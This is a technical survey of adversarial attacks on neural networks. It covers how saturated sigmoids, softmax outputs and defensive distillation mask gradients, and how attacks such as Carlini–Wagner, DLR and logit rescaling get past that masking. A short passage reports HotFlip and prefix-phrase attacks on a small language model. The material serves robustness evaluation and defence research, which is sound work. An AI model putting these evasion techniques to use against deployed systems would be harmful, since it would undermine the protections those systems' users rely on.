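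If the logits match their prediction but the mask doesn't, the failure comes from the sigmoid. If the logits don't match either, δ is also too large for the linear approximation to hold in the rest of the network. The test works even if v isn't an eigenvector, because u is the measured response to v. Repeating it at different values of δ would show where each prediction fails. At δ = 3, the predicted RMS change in the mask for the photograph with λ = −14.5 is only about 0.1, so the limit of 1 matters much less.

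If the logits had stayed exactly linear at δ = 369, they would have changed by an RMS of at least 50, because the sigmoid's slope is at most ¼ and the RMS change in the predicted mask is 12. Almost every pixel where v is not close to 0 would then be entirely black or white, depending on the sign of λvᵢ. Such a mask would be evidence that the logits had stayed nearly linear.

In principle, the formula ln(p/(1 − p)) recovers the logits from the mask. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sigmoid to exactly 1 once the logit is above about 17. At the δ that Shibata and colleagues used, many of the values could be lost, so the logits would have to be recorded directly.

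### Segmentation attacks that account for confidence

More recent attacks on segmentation networks choose which pixels to push based on the network's confidence. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou et al., 2026) explains why plain PGD does badly on these networks. The standard loss sums the losses at every pixel, and its gradient with respect to a pixel's logits is small if the network is confident and correct. The gradient is largest at pixels that the attack has already flipped. With two classes, it is 99 times as large at a pixel whose correct class has a probability of 0.01 as at one where that probability is 0.99.

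The attack uses a different loss, which multiplies the usual gradient at each pixel by p^(1−q), where p is the probability of the correct class and q is a number the attacker chooses. At q = −1, the pixel at 0.99 gets 99 times as much weight as the pixel at 0.01. The attack starts with a negative q to focus on pixels with high p, then gradually raises q to 1, which restores the standard loss. Across three datasets, it had the best average rank of the attacks compared.

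*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) reports that attacking pixels with a confidence of 1 had minimal effect, and argues that an attack should use differences in confidence to find the pixels that are easiest to change.

According to Matyasko and colleagues, early attacks based on plain PGD created the mistaken belief that segmentation networks are inherently more robust than classifiers. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports that CosPGD, which weights each pixel separately, reduced mIoU, a measure of the overlap between predicted and true regions, to nearly 0 for almost every segmentation method tested. The limit on each pixel's probability evidently did not protect the whole mask.

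### Autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and rebuilds the image from it. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016), the attacker tries to make the autoencoder produce a chosen target image instead. Attacking the output directly only blurred it, so Tabacof and colleagues searched for a small perturbation that made the latent code resemble that of the target image.

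Researchers ran the attack on 25 pairs of images, using 100 different penalties on perturbation size for each pair. The rebuilt image approached the target almost in proportion to the size of the perturbation, until the latent code essentially matched the target's and the curve levelled off. They had hoped instead to find a point where a slightly larger perturbation would suddenly produce the target.

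They did find sudden jumps when they attacked classifiers on the same datasets and plotted the probability of the target class. The relation was nearly linear again after they converted the probabilities back to logits, so the final layer had hidden the linearity. Shibata and colleagues didn't do this kind of check.

The straight lines are weaker evidence that the network is linear than they appear to be. Tabacof and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every penalty, so the points on a curve may not lie in one direction from the original image. They also suggest that converting logits to probabilities helps the attacker, because a proportional change in the logits becomes a much larger change in probability. But the target class overtakes the original one at the same point on both scales. Classifiers are easier to attack at least partly because the attacker only has to raise one class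 above the others, whereas rebuilding a target image requires controlling every pixel.

How resistant an autoencoder appears also depends on which layer the attacker targets. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) attacked both the latent code and the output, and measured resistance on a scale where values near 1 mean the attack mostly fails. Averaged over all their models and datasets, resistance was 0.46 against attacks on the latent code and 0.33 against attacks on the output. The difference was much larger for one recurrent autoencoder, which rebuilds the image in 16 steps (0.95 compared with 0.47).

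Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, found that attacks on autoencoders can fail because some layers shrink certain directions almost to nothing, which can make the attack's gradient vanish during backpropagation. Their attack multiplies the change in the output by the sum of the changes in the earlier layers, so those layers can still supply a useful gradient when the one from the output is close to 0. It damaged the autoencoders they tested more than existing attacks did.

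### Regression networks

A regression network predicts a quantity, such as a temperature or an arrival time, and often has no function after its last layer to limit the output. Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues attacked four such networks in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (2021). For each input, they computed the perturbation that should change the output most according to the Jacobian, tried it with both signs, and kept the more harmful one. Trying both signs would make sense for a sigmoid too, because an output pixel at 0.99 can fall much further than it can rise.

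When they doubled the ℓ2 budget, the average change in the output roughly doubled:

| Prediction task | Change at the smaller budget | Change at twice the budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a power plant | 0.0040 | 0.0080 | 2.0 |
| Quality of red wine | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| Age of abalone | 0.36 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Arrival time of flights | 0.0118 | 0.0240 | 2.0 |

The linear approximation predicts a ratio of exactly 2. Further gradient steps improved the perturbation only marginally, which also suggests that these networks were close to linear within the budget. However, the budgets were small, at most 0.2 on inputs rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and each network had only a handful of input variables. The results therefore provide little evidence about perturbations as large as those in the car experiment.

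Larger networks can be less linear. Balda and colleagues attacked a network that colours black-and-white photographs. When they recomputed the linear approximation at each of 20 steps, the output quality was more than 10 decibels lower than with a single step, so the mean squared error was more than ten times as large. They also attacked autoencoders, which were more robust.

When Balda and colleagues attacked a colourisation network, they faced a problem that doesn't arise with classifiers. The attacker usually doesn't know the true colours, so the natural aim is to maximise the squared distance between the new output and the original one. At the original image that distance is at its minimum, 0, so its gradient is also 0 and gives no direction. They either started from a random point nearby or used JᵀJ, where J is the network's Jacobian, which still indicates the most sensitive direction.

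An attack can cause very large errors when a network's output has no limit. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an attack raised an undefended network's root-mean-square error on wine data from 0.75 to more than 15. If the network predicted quality scores from 0 to 10, as in Gupta and colleagues' wine data, a sigmoid scaled to that range would have kept every error to 10 or less, but the network could still have given the best wine the lowest possible score.

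### A network with both kinds of output

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network that looks for faint inserts in scans of a plastic test object. One part of the network produces a confidence score between 0 and 1 through a sigmoid, and another estimates the insert's coordinates. The researchers attacked the two parts separately.

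FGSM changed the confidence class in up to 75% of cases at intermediate perturbation sizes. It succeeded against the coordinates in about 25% of cases with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones, so the sigmoid output was easier to attack with FGSM. A slower attack that searches for the smallest sufficient perturbation succeeded in close to 50% of cases on both outputs.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Balli and colleagues divided the confidence score into four classes, so a modest change could move it into the next class. For the coordinates, they used distance thresholds based on how accurately people locate inserts of each size. The two outputs also come from different parts of the network and were trained with different losses. Isolating the sigmoid's effect would require attacking the same trained network at the same budgets with and without its final sigmoid,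 and converting any threshold on the output to the matching threshold on the logit.

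## Does pushing hidden units into saturation protect a network?

Unlike a sigmoid after the last layer, saturated hidden units can change which inputs fool a network, because they may stop a small change to the image before it reaches the logits. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) tried to use this as a defence in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*.

### Training a network to leave the linear regime

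Nayebi and Ganguli started from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples arise when a network adds up many small weighted inputs. Neurons in the brain seem not to rely on such large sums. They receive signals on branched fibres called dendrites, and Nayebi and Ganguli estimate that only tens to hundreds of these signals can add up linearly. Beyond that, the fibres respond more like switches, and many parts of them are far below or far above the switching point, where a small change has little effect.

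Nayebi and Ganguli didn't model dendrites. They trained ordinary networks to minimise

standard loss + λ Σ φ(h)

where h is the total that a unit receives before its activation function, and the sum covers every unit in every layer, including the logits. The function φ is large when a unit is far from saturation. For sigmoid units they used the slope, φ(h) = σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). For ReLUs they used max(0, h), the distance to the negative side, where a ReLU is flat. Goroshin and LeCun had introduced this kind of penalty for autoencoders in 2013. Penalising the whole Jacobian would have been more direct, but it is expensive for large networks.

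The strength λ had to start at 0 and rise gradually during training. It rose to 1.74 in steps of 0.001 for the sigmoid network, but to only about 0.00000004 for the fully connected ReLU network. Nayebi and Ganguli found a workable schedule more easily for a convolutional network.

They then attacked the MNIST test images using FGSM with ε = 0.25, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy on clean images and the second is the accuracy under attack:

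| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6%, 0% | 98.1%, 0.41% | 99.35%, 5.62% |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 92.27%, 81.71% | 92.29%, 91.04% | 99.32%, 83.83% |
| Saturated | 97.01%, 94.43% | 95.24%, 94.59% | 99.33%, 98.45% |

The saturated networks did better under attack than the adversarially trained ones, although their training included no adversarial examples. The sigmoid network's accuracy on clean images also fell by less than one percentage point.

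### The case that the gain was real

Nayebi and Ganguli knew that FGSM is a weak attack, so they also tried to turn images into chosen wrong classes with many gradient steps. For some pairs of classes, such as changing a 3 into a 7, they couldn't fool the saturated network even after 30 million steps. They also tried L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from successive gradients. It always fooled the ordinary network, usually within one or two steps. In most cases, it couldn't fool the saturated network within 1,000 steps. When they started from the image classified most confidently in each class, it succeeded for only five pairs of classes.

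The networks' hidden outputs offer a possible explanation. In both kinds of network, images of the same digit produced similar hidden outputs, but the clusters for different digits were much farther apart in the saturated network. An attacker would presumably have to change an image more to move its hidden output from one cluster to another.

They also moved gradually from an image of one digit to an image of another and measured how quickly the output probabilities changed. The ordinary network's output changed fairly smoothly, while the saturated network's stayed flat for long stretches and then changed abruptly where the predicted class changed. At these points the saturated network was sensitive to only one direction in the input, whereas the ordinary network was sensitive to several.

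The saturated networks' weights had heavy tails, meaning most were close to 0 and a few were very large. Heavy tails can protect even a linear classifier. In the 10,000-input example, the attack moved the logit by 5. If 100 of the weights were 0.1 or −0.1 and the rest 0, the weights would have the same ℓ2 norm, but the attack would move the logit by only 0.5. Nayebi and Ganguli simulated linear classifiers with 20,000 inputs and compared the smallest successful ε with the typical size of an input's entries. Heavy tails raised this ratio by almost 40%. Drawing the weights from a layer of the saturated network instead of the ordinary one raised it by up to 300%.

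None of this establishes how close the nearest adversarial example is. A path between two digits crosses the decision boundary, but a much shorter path in another direction may cross it too. The distance between clusters is also hard to interpret without knowing how far a small change to the image can move the hidden outputs. Gradient attacks also have no useful gradient to follow on flat stretches.

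### Gradients that were exactly zero

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own saturated networks with the same penalty. Their sigmoid network classified 97.2% of clean digits correctly and 96.6% under FGSM attack, so the defence appeared to work. Its weights and hidden activations also resembled those that Nayebi and Ganguli had described.

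Brendel and Bethge then examined the gradients. More than 98% of the entries were exactly zero, and the rest were about 16 orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM left these images unchanged. On the remaining images, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

Brendel and Bethge got a usable gradient by lowering the gain of the sigmoids, the factor k in σ(kh). A unit with a total input of 5,000 has an output of almost exactly 1 and a slope too small for a computer to represent. With a gain of 0.001, its output is still 0.993, but its slope with respect to kh is 0.007, which is large enough to compute with. They used the lower gain only to compute the gradient for making FGSM examples, then gave those examples to the original saturated network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%.

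In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated instead. Scaling down the logits while computing the gradient reduced its accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

The low-gain network was used only to find the perturbations, and the original network misclassified the perturbed images. Adversarial examples therefore existed within the budget for nearly all the images. This is gradient masking, in which a gradient attack fails because the gradient is missing or misleading, even though adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists numerical instability as one cause of gradient masking and notes that a defence can produce this masking unintentionally.

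Brendel and Bethge didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they couldn't be certain that the same attack would work on the original networks. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical effect. The longer attacks in the 2017 paper don't settle the matter, because they all relied on the saturated network's own gradient, which is of little use even over millions of steps if it consists mostly of zeros and rounding errors.

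The reply also weakens the argument that heavy-tailed weights protect a network. Brendel and Bethge's saturated network had such weights, but its accuracy under attack was 1.7%, no better than the 2.5% of their ordinary network under FGSM. But they tested only one, fairly large perturbation size, so saturation or heavy tails might still have helped against smaller perturbations.

Other networks with switch-like units have the same problem. Binary networks limit their weights, and sometimes their activations, to two values. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) attributes their apparent robustness to gradient masking. Rescaling improved the attacks without changing the networks' predictions. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) lists saturated activation functions among the simple ways to mask a gradient, and describes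 an attack that avoids the problem by using only the network's final predictions.

### Why a saturated unit can still switch

Fontana (2021), in *AND/OR Trade-off in Artificial Neurons*, attributes the weakness of the saturation defence to large weights. The penalty favours large total inputs to hidden units, which a network can produce by enlarging its weights. Larger weights also amplify the attacker's perturbation, as enlarging the logits does at the output.

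Suppose a hidden sigmoid unit receives 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. In one version, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and the unit's total is 0.2. In the other, the weights are 100 times as large and the total is 20. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the total by 7.84ε in the first version and by 784ε in the second. The unit's output is then:

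| ε | Output with small weights | Output with large weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.530 | 1.000 |
| 0.02 | 0.511 | 0.987 |
| 0.03 | 0.491 | 0.029 |
| 0.04 | 0.472 | 0.000 |

Very small changes have almost no effect on the saturated unit. But both units' totals reach 0 at the same ε, about 0.026, and past that point the saturated unit switches off almost completely, while the other unit's output has barely changed. The MNIST tests allowed an ε of up to 0.25, nearly ten times as large.

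The example also explains why lowering the gain works. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(20) rounds to 1, so the computed slope is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. With a gain of 0.01, the large-weight unit behaves like the small-weight one, with a slope close to its maximum. The two units' weights have the same signs, so FGSM finds the right direction. In a network with several layers, changing the gain also changes how much each unit contributes to the gradient, so the direction is only approximate, but Brendel and Bethge's results show that it can be good enough for the attack.

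### Keeping the weights small

Fontana tried to keep the benefit of saturation without relying on zero gradients. He distinguishes OR-like units, which many different combinations of inputs can activate, from AND-like units, which become active only when particular inputs are high together. With two inputs and weights of 1, a bias of −0.9 makes a unit OR-like, because one input of 0.9 is enough to bring the total to 0. A bias of −1.8 makes it AND-like, because both inputs must then be high. Fontana suspects that OR-like units make networks fragile, since many small contributions can activate them.

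His training method combines several measures:

- Before each batch, it rescales every unit's positive weights to sum to 1. It also limits the absolute values of the negative weights to a sum of at most 1.
- It passes each input to a unit through the sigmoid σ(4x), which reduces the influence of low values, and uses σ(8x) as the activation function.
- It rewards units whose outputs vary more on real data than on scrambled data, in which each input keeps its usual range of values but no longer varies together with the others. Such units respond to inputs that occur together.
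- It rewards saturation, as Nayebi and Ganguli did.

Rescaling the weights prevents the network from reaching saturation just by making them larger. A unit's total can approach 1 only if the inputs with positive weights are high together. Rescaling also limits how far an attacker can move the total. In the 784-input example, if half the weights are 1 and half are −1, they become 1/392 and −1/392. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25 then moves the total by at most 0.5, compared with 196 before rescaling. This doesn't guarantee that the whole network is robust, because the steep activation function still allows each layer to enlarge a small change up to fourfold.

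Fontana tested a fully connected network on MNIST:

| ε | Ordinary training, FGSM | Fontana's method, FGSM | Fontana's method, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 0.05 | 77.4% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| 0.10 | 29.4% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.20 | 1.5% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 71.4% | 56.9% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, and PGD lowers it more than FGSM does. If nearly all the gradients were zero, both attacks would leave accuracy almost unchanged, as FGSM did in Brendel and Bethge's reproduction. So the gradient was informative for many images, though it could have been misleading for others, and Fontana didn't test attacks that work without it. He reports results only for all the measures together, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from limiting the weights and how much from saturation. He presents the results as a hint that the approach deserves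 more work.

### Keeping spiking units away from their threshold

The idea has since returned in spiking networks. At each short time step, a unit in such a network sends a 1 if its internal potential has reached a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that units close to the threshold cause most of the vulnerability, because a small disturbance can flip their output. They penalise every unit whose potential lies within a margin of the threshold and, like Nayebi and Ganguli, gradually strengthen the penalty. They also add random noise to the potentials, so that a small shift changes only the probability of a spike.

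On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and no adversarial training, the method raised accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, from 14.05% to 51.40%. Under PGD with 40 steps, it raised accuracy only from 0% to 0.45%, so nearly all the apparent protection disappeared when the attacker took more steps.

The method did better when combined with adversarial training, raising accuracy under the 40-step attack from 12.93% to 20.11%. But the penalty may not have caused this improvement. Wang and colleagues tested the penalty and the noise separately on a CIFAR-100 network trained with a stronger form of adversarial training. The penalty alone raised accuracy under FGSM from 20.9% to 26.2% but lowered it under 40-step PGD from 6.9% to 6.2%. The noise alone raised accuracy under PGD to 9.1%.

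Attacks on spiking networks are also especially easy to weaken by accident. The slope of a spiking unit's output is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, so engineers replace it with a bump around the threshold, called a surrogate gradient. If the bump is too narrow, most of the computed gradients are 0, and if it is too wide, they no longer reflect how the loss changes. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack that sets the width of the bump to the standard deviation of the units' potentials, much as Brendel and Bethge adjusted the gain. Training that moves potentials away from the threshold leaves fewer of them under a bump of fixed width, so an attack that doesn't adjust the width can get weaker even if the network is no safer.

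### Masking presented as protection

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, treat gradient masking as an advantage. They studied networks that monitor computer traffic for intrusions, and tested about 2,200 configurations with different depths, numbers of input features and activation functions. The attacks succeeded less often against networks with ReLUs than against networks with tanh or ELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU). Shallower networks were also harder to fool, and so, in general, were networks with fewer features.

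The recommended network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and uses 30 features. At ε = 0.5, or half a standard deviation of each numerical feature, attacks fooled it less than 30% of the time. They succeeded more than half the time against deeper ReLU networks that used all 123 features, even after adversarial training.

elShehaby and Matrawy explain the advantage of ReLUs by gradient masking. Inactive ReLUs block the gradient on its way back to the input. If this explanation is right, the low success rate says little about security. *Busting the Paper Ballot* notes that researchers often test defences with attacks like FGSM and PGD, only for later attacks that overcome gradient masking to break them.

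The explanation may also be wrong. An inactive ReLU has a slope of 0 because it doesn't respond to small changes, so the gradient is correct there. An attack can still work when some units have zero slope, as long as enough others are active. FGSM reduced Nayebi and Ganguli's ordinary ReLU network to 0.41% accuracy. Tanh units also saturate, on both sides, so if flat regions alone protected a network, tanh should have done better than it did.

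The experiments can't distinguish masking from real protection. elShehaby and Matrawy used FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without a random start. All three follow the gradient of the network under attack, so masking would weaken them all. Larger budgets could provide a partial check. *Keep It Real* (2025) argues that if a model consistently fails at larger budgets, its robustness at smaller ones is more likely to be real, because changing the budget doesn't affect masking. A more direct check would be Brendel and Bethge's approach, which takes the gradient from a related network. elShehaby and Matrawy had already trained tanh and ELU networks on the same traffic, and their attacks worked well on those networks, so they could have tried the resulting adversarial examples on the ReLU networks. If the examples had fooled the ReLU networks too, masking would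 have been at least part of the explanation.

Shallow networks with fewer features may still be safer for other reasons, such as giving an attacker fewer small changes to add up. But masking is a poor reason to trust them, because it does nothing to stop simple changes that don't need gradients. Real intruders rarely have access to gradients and are more likely to use such changes, as elShehaby and Matrawy point out.

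A gradient-free attack can test a defense only if it is strong enough to fool an unprotected model. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) restricted some layers of a small language model to non-negative weights. They suggest that saturated units in those layers weaken the gradients that attackers use. HotFlip, an attack that uses the gradient to choose which words or word fragments to replace, succeeded on 19% of texts, compared with 63% for a similar model without the restriction. They also searched without gradients for short phrases that would disrupt the model when placed before any text. These phrases raised the loss by less than 1% in every model, including the unprotected ones, so the test couldn't show whether the restricted model was safer or only harder to attack with gradients.

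## When a saturated output removes the gradient, is the network safer?

A saturated sigmoid or softmax at the end of a network can stop a gradient attack without making any image harder to misclassify. The function doesn't affect which class the network predicts, so every adversarial example still exists. The attack fails because it follows the gradient of the loss, which contains a factor that shrinks as the output saturates. In computer arithmetic, that factor can round to exactly 0.

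### The loss gradient at a confident answer

For a softmax output with correct class c, the standard loss (also called cross-entropy) is

L = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln(e^z₁ + … + e^zₘ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to zᵢ is e^zᵢ divided by the sum, which is pᵢ. The term −z_c contributes −1 when i is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss is therefore

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

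where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A sigmoid output with the standard yes-or-no loss gives the same result, p − y. If the answer is "yes", for example, the derivative of −ln p is −1/p. Multiplying it by the sigmoid's slope p(1 − p) gives −(1 − p), so the logarithm cancels one of the two factors that make the sigmoid flat.

Squared error has no logarithm to cancel anything. If the loss is ½(p − y)², its derivative with respect to the logit is

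(p − y) p(1 − p)

Here are both derivatives when the correct answer is "yes":

| Logit | Output p | Standard loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0025 | −0.998 | −0.0025 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | −0.0025 | −0.000006 |
| 12 | 0.999994 | −0.000006 | −0.00000000004 |

The standard loss and squared error both have tiny gradients when the network is confident and right. When it is confident and wrong, the standard loss has nearly its largest possible gradient, but squared error still has almost none.

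With the standard loss and a logit of 12, each entry of the input gradient is about six millionths the size of the matching entry in the logit's gradient. This doesn't weaken FGSM, which uses only the signs, or an ℓ2 attack that divides the gradient by its length. Only an attack that moves in proportion to the raw gradient would stall.

### Where rounding produces an exact zero

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out that once the computer has stored a gradient as exactly 0, neither taking its sign nor multiplying it by a large number can recover it.

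How soon this happens depends on how the program calculates the sigmoid. Suppose it computes 1/(1 + e^−z) directly with 32-bit floating-point numbers, where the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. At z = 16, e^−z is about 0.00000011, which is enough to change the sum. At z = 17, it is about 0.00000004, less than half the gap to the next number, so the sum rounds to 1. The output is then exactly 1, so p − y and every entry of the input gradient are exactly 0.

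At a logit of −17, with a correct answer of "no", the network is just as confident, but the gradient does not round to zero. There p − y is 0.00000004 − 0, and 32-bit arithmetic can store very small numbers accurately, though it loses small differences from 1. The smallest number it can store with full precision is about 1.2 × 10^−38, so the gradient would start to lose precision only at a logit of about −87. A program could also preserve the gradient on the "yes" side by computing −σ(−z) instead of σ(z) − 1, since the two are equal in exact arithmetic.

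A softmax has some of this protection built in. When the correct class's probability rounds to 1, its entry in p − y becomes 0, but the entries for the wrong classes can still be stored as small positive numbers. They all round to 0 only when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by roughly 87 to 104, depending on how the software treats numbers too small to store with full precision. Few networks reach such gaps by accident, but some defences produce very large ones.

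### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed one of the best-known of these defences, defensive distillation. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a first network with a high temperature, such as 20.
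2. Use that network, still at the high temperature, to label the training images with probabilities instead of single classes.
3. Train a second network on these labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 when using the second network.

Step 4 makes the network extremely confident. At T = 20, a 95% probability for one class against one other class requires a logit gap of 20 × 2.94 = 58.9. At T = 1, the same gap leaves the other class with a probability of about 3 × 10^−26. Lowering the temperature from 20 to 1 multiplies every input to the softmax by 20, which never changes the predicted class. Any robustness the distilled network has must therefore come from its training, since step 4 can only hide the gradient.

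In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that attacks could still fool distilled networks. Their attack works on the logits. In the form now common for untargeted attacks, it raises

max zᵢ − z_c

where the maximum is over the wrong classes. This quantity is negative while the network is right and positive once it is wrong. Its derivative is 1 for the leading wrong logit and −1 for the correct one, however confident the network is.

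Tuna and colleagues attacked four CIFAR-10 networks, including one distilled at a temperature of 50. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused the network to misclassify. The iterative attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, and the other two had an ℓ2 budget of 0.798.

| Attack | Ordinary | Distilled | Added sigmoid | Added tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 93.5% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
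| Iterative FGSM, chosen target class | 57.4% | 57.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

Distillation greatly weakened the iterative attack that used the standard loss. It did nothing against the Carlini–Wagner attack and almost nothing against DeepFool, whose steps don't change when all the logits are multiplied by the same number.

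It also failed against the standard loss when the attacker aimed at a particular wrong class. The attacker then lowers the loss for the target class t, so t replaces the correct class in the formula. The derivative for its logit is p_t − 1, which is almost −1 because p_t is almost 0. Tuna and colleagues credit this explanation to Katzir and colleagues. A defender can't remove this gradient by making the network more confident in the right class, because that makes p_t even smaller.

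### Adding a second saturating function

The last two columns of the table belong to a defence that Tuna and colleagues designed to remove the gradient for targeted attacks as well. They put a sigmoid or tanh between the logits and the softmax, trained the network with a high temperature inside this extra function, and dropped the temperature afterwards. With a sigmoid, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit k becomes

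(p_k − y_k) s_k(1 − s_k)

where s_k = σ(z_k) is the value passed to the softmax. Training pushes s_k towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Either way s_k(1 − s_k) is close to 0, so the gradient vanishes whether the attacker targets a class or not. This is the same extra factor as in squared error.

The softmax itself is far from saturated in these networks. With ten classes, the correct class gets its highest probability when the softmax input is 1 for that class and 0 for the other nine. That probability is e/(e + 9), or 23.2%. The factor p_k − y_k for the correct class therefore always has a magnitude of at least 0.768, and all the masking comes from the added sigmoid.

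The networks' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images dropped from 83.95% to 82.37% with the sigmoid and 80.15% with tanh. But every attack in the table, including the Carlini–Wagner attack that had beaten distillation, succeeded on at most 3% of images.

But Tuna and colleagues assumed that the attacker uses the model as it is, and they reported no attack on the logits before the added function. If the Carlini–Wagner loss compares the values s_k, its gradient also vanishes because it contains the factor s_k(1 − s_k). An attacker who knows the weights can leave out the added layer and compare the original logits z_k. Both networks give the same answers except where rounding makes two of the s_k equal, so an adversarial example for the shortened network also works on the full one.

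Nothing in the design suggests that the shortened network would resist this attack better than an ordinary one, although the training might have affected its resistance. Tuna and colleagues attribute DeepFool's failure to the added non-linearity. A simpler explanation is that DeepFool divides by a gradient that is now nearly 0, so it computes steps far larger than the budget allows.

### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

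Large logits also masked the gradient in a defence designed with a different aim. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Its loss gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and 100 steps of PGD with the standard loss were ineffective. Croce and Hein then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before computing the loss, much as Brendel and Bethge had lowered the gain of hidden units. The gradients returned and the measured accuracy fell sharply.

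An attacker would have to find a suitable divisor for each network. The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids most of the problem, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble there too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_c − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The maximum is again over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 6, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −20/50, which is the same loss, and adding 10 to each logit also leaves it unchanged. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network is right and positive when it is wrong. Because of the denominator, raising only the second logit towards the first increases the loss more than raising all the wrong logits together, which favours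 changing the answer.

Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Under APGD, average accuracy was 54.0% with the standard loss, 49.5% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.5% with DLR. They included the standard loss and a targeted version of DLR in AutoAttack. When they ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, all but two had lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and 13 were lower by more than 10 percentage points.

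Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep the standard loss and look for the best scale at every step. They divide the logits by the gap Δ between the top two and multiply them by a number t. While the network is still right, this multiplies the most useful part of the gradient by

(t/Δ)(1 − p)

where p is the top class's probability after rescaling. If t is too large, the softmax saturates and 1 − p vanishes. If t is too small, t/Δ does.

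With two classes, the factor equals t/(Δ(1 + e^t)) and is largest at t ≈ 1.28. For the distilled network's gap of 58.9, choosing this t raises the factor from about 3 × 10^−26 to 0.0047. An earlier version of the method, from 2023, always used t = 1, which would give 0.0046. The best t is therefore hardly better than a rough guess, and the experiments agree. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on Atzmon and colleagues' defence, which classifies 81.3% of clean images correctly:

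| Loss | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Standard | 79.12% |
| DLR | 45.10% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 40.07% |
| Rescaled, t = 1 | 40.15% |
| Rescaled, best t | 40.12% |

The standard loss made this network look almost twice as robust as it was. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget, rescaling with the best t lowered measured accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues also attribute these smaller differences to rounding error, but their analysis doesn't establish this. They treat the rounding error as an absolute amount of up to 2^−23, or about 0.0000001, in 32-bit arithmetic. That is right for a subtraction such as p − 1, but a small probability stored by itself keeps its seven significant digits until it approaches 10^−38.

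Rescaling the logits also changes the direction of the gradient when there are more than two classes. If two wrong logits are 2 and 3 below the top one, the softmax gives the closer class 2.7 times the weight of the other. Halving the logits reduces that ratio to 1.6. For networks that aren't extremely confident, this change of direction seems a more likely reason for the improvement.

### Zero gradients without any defence

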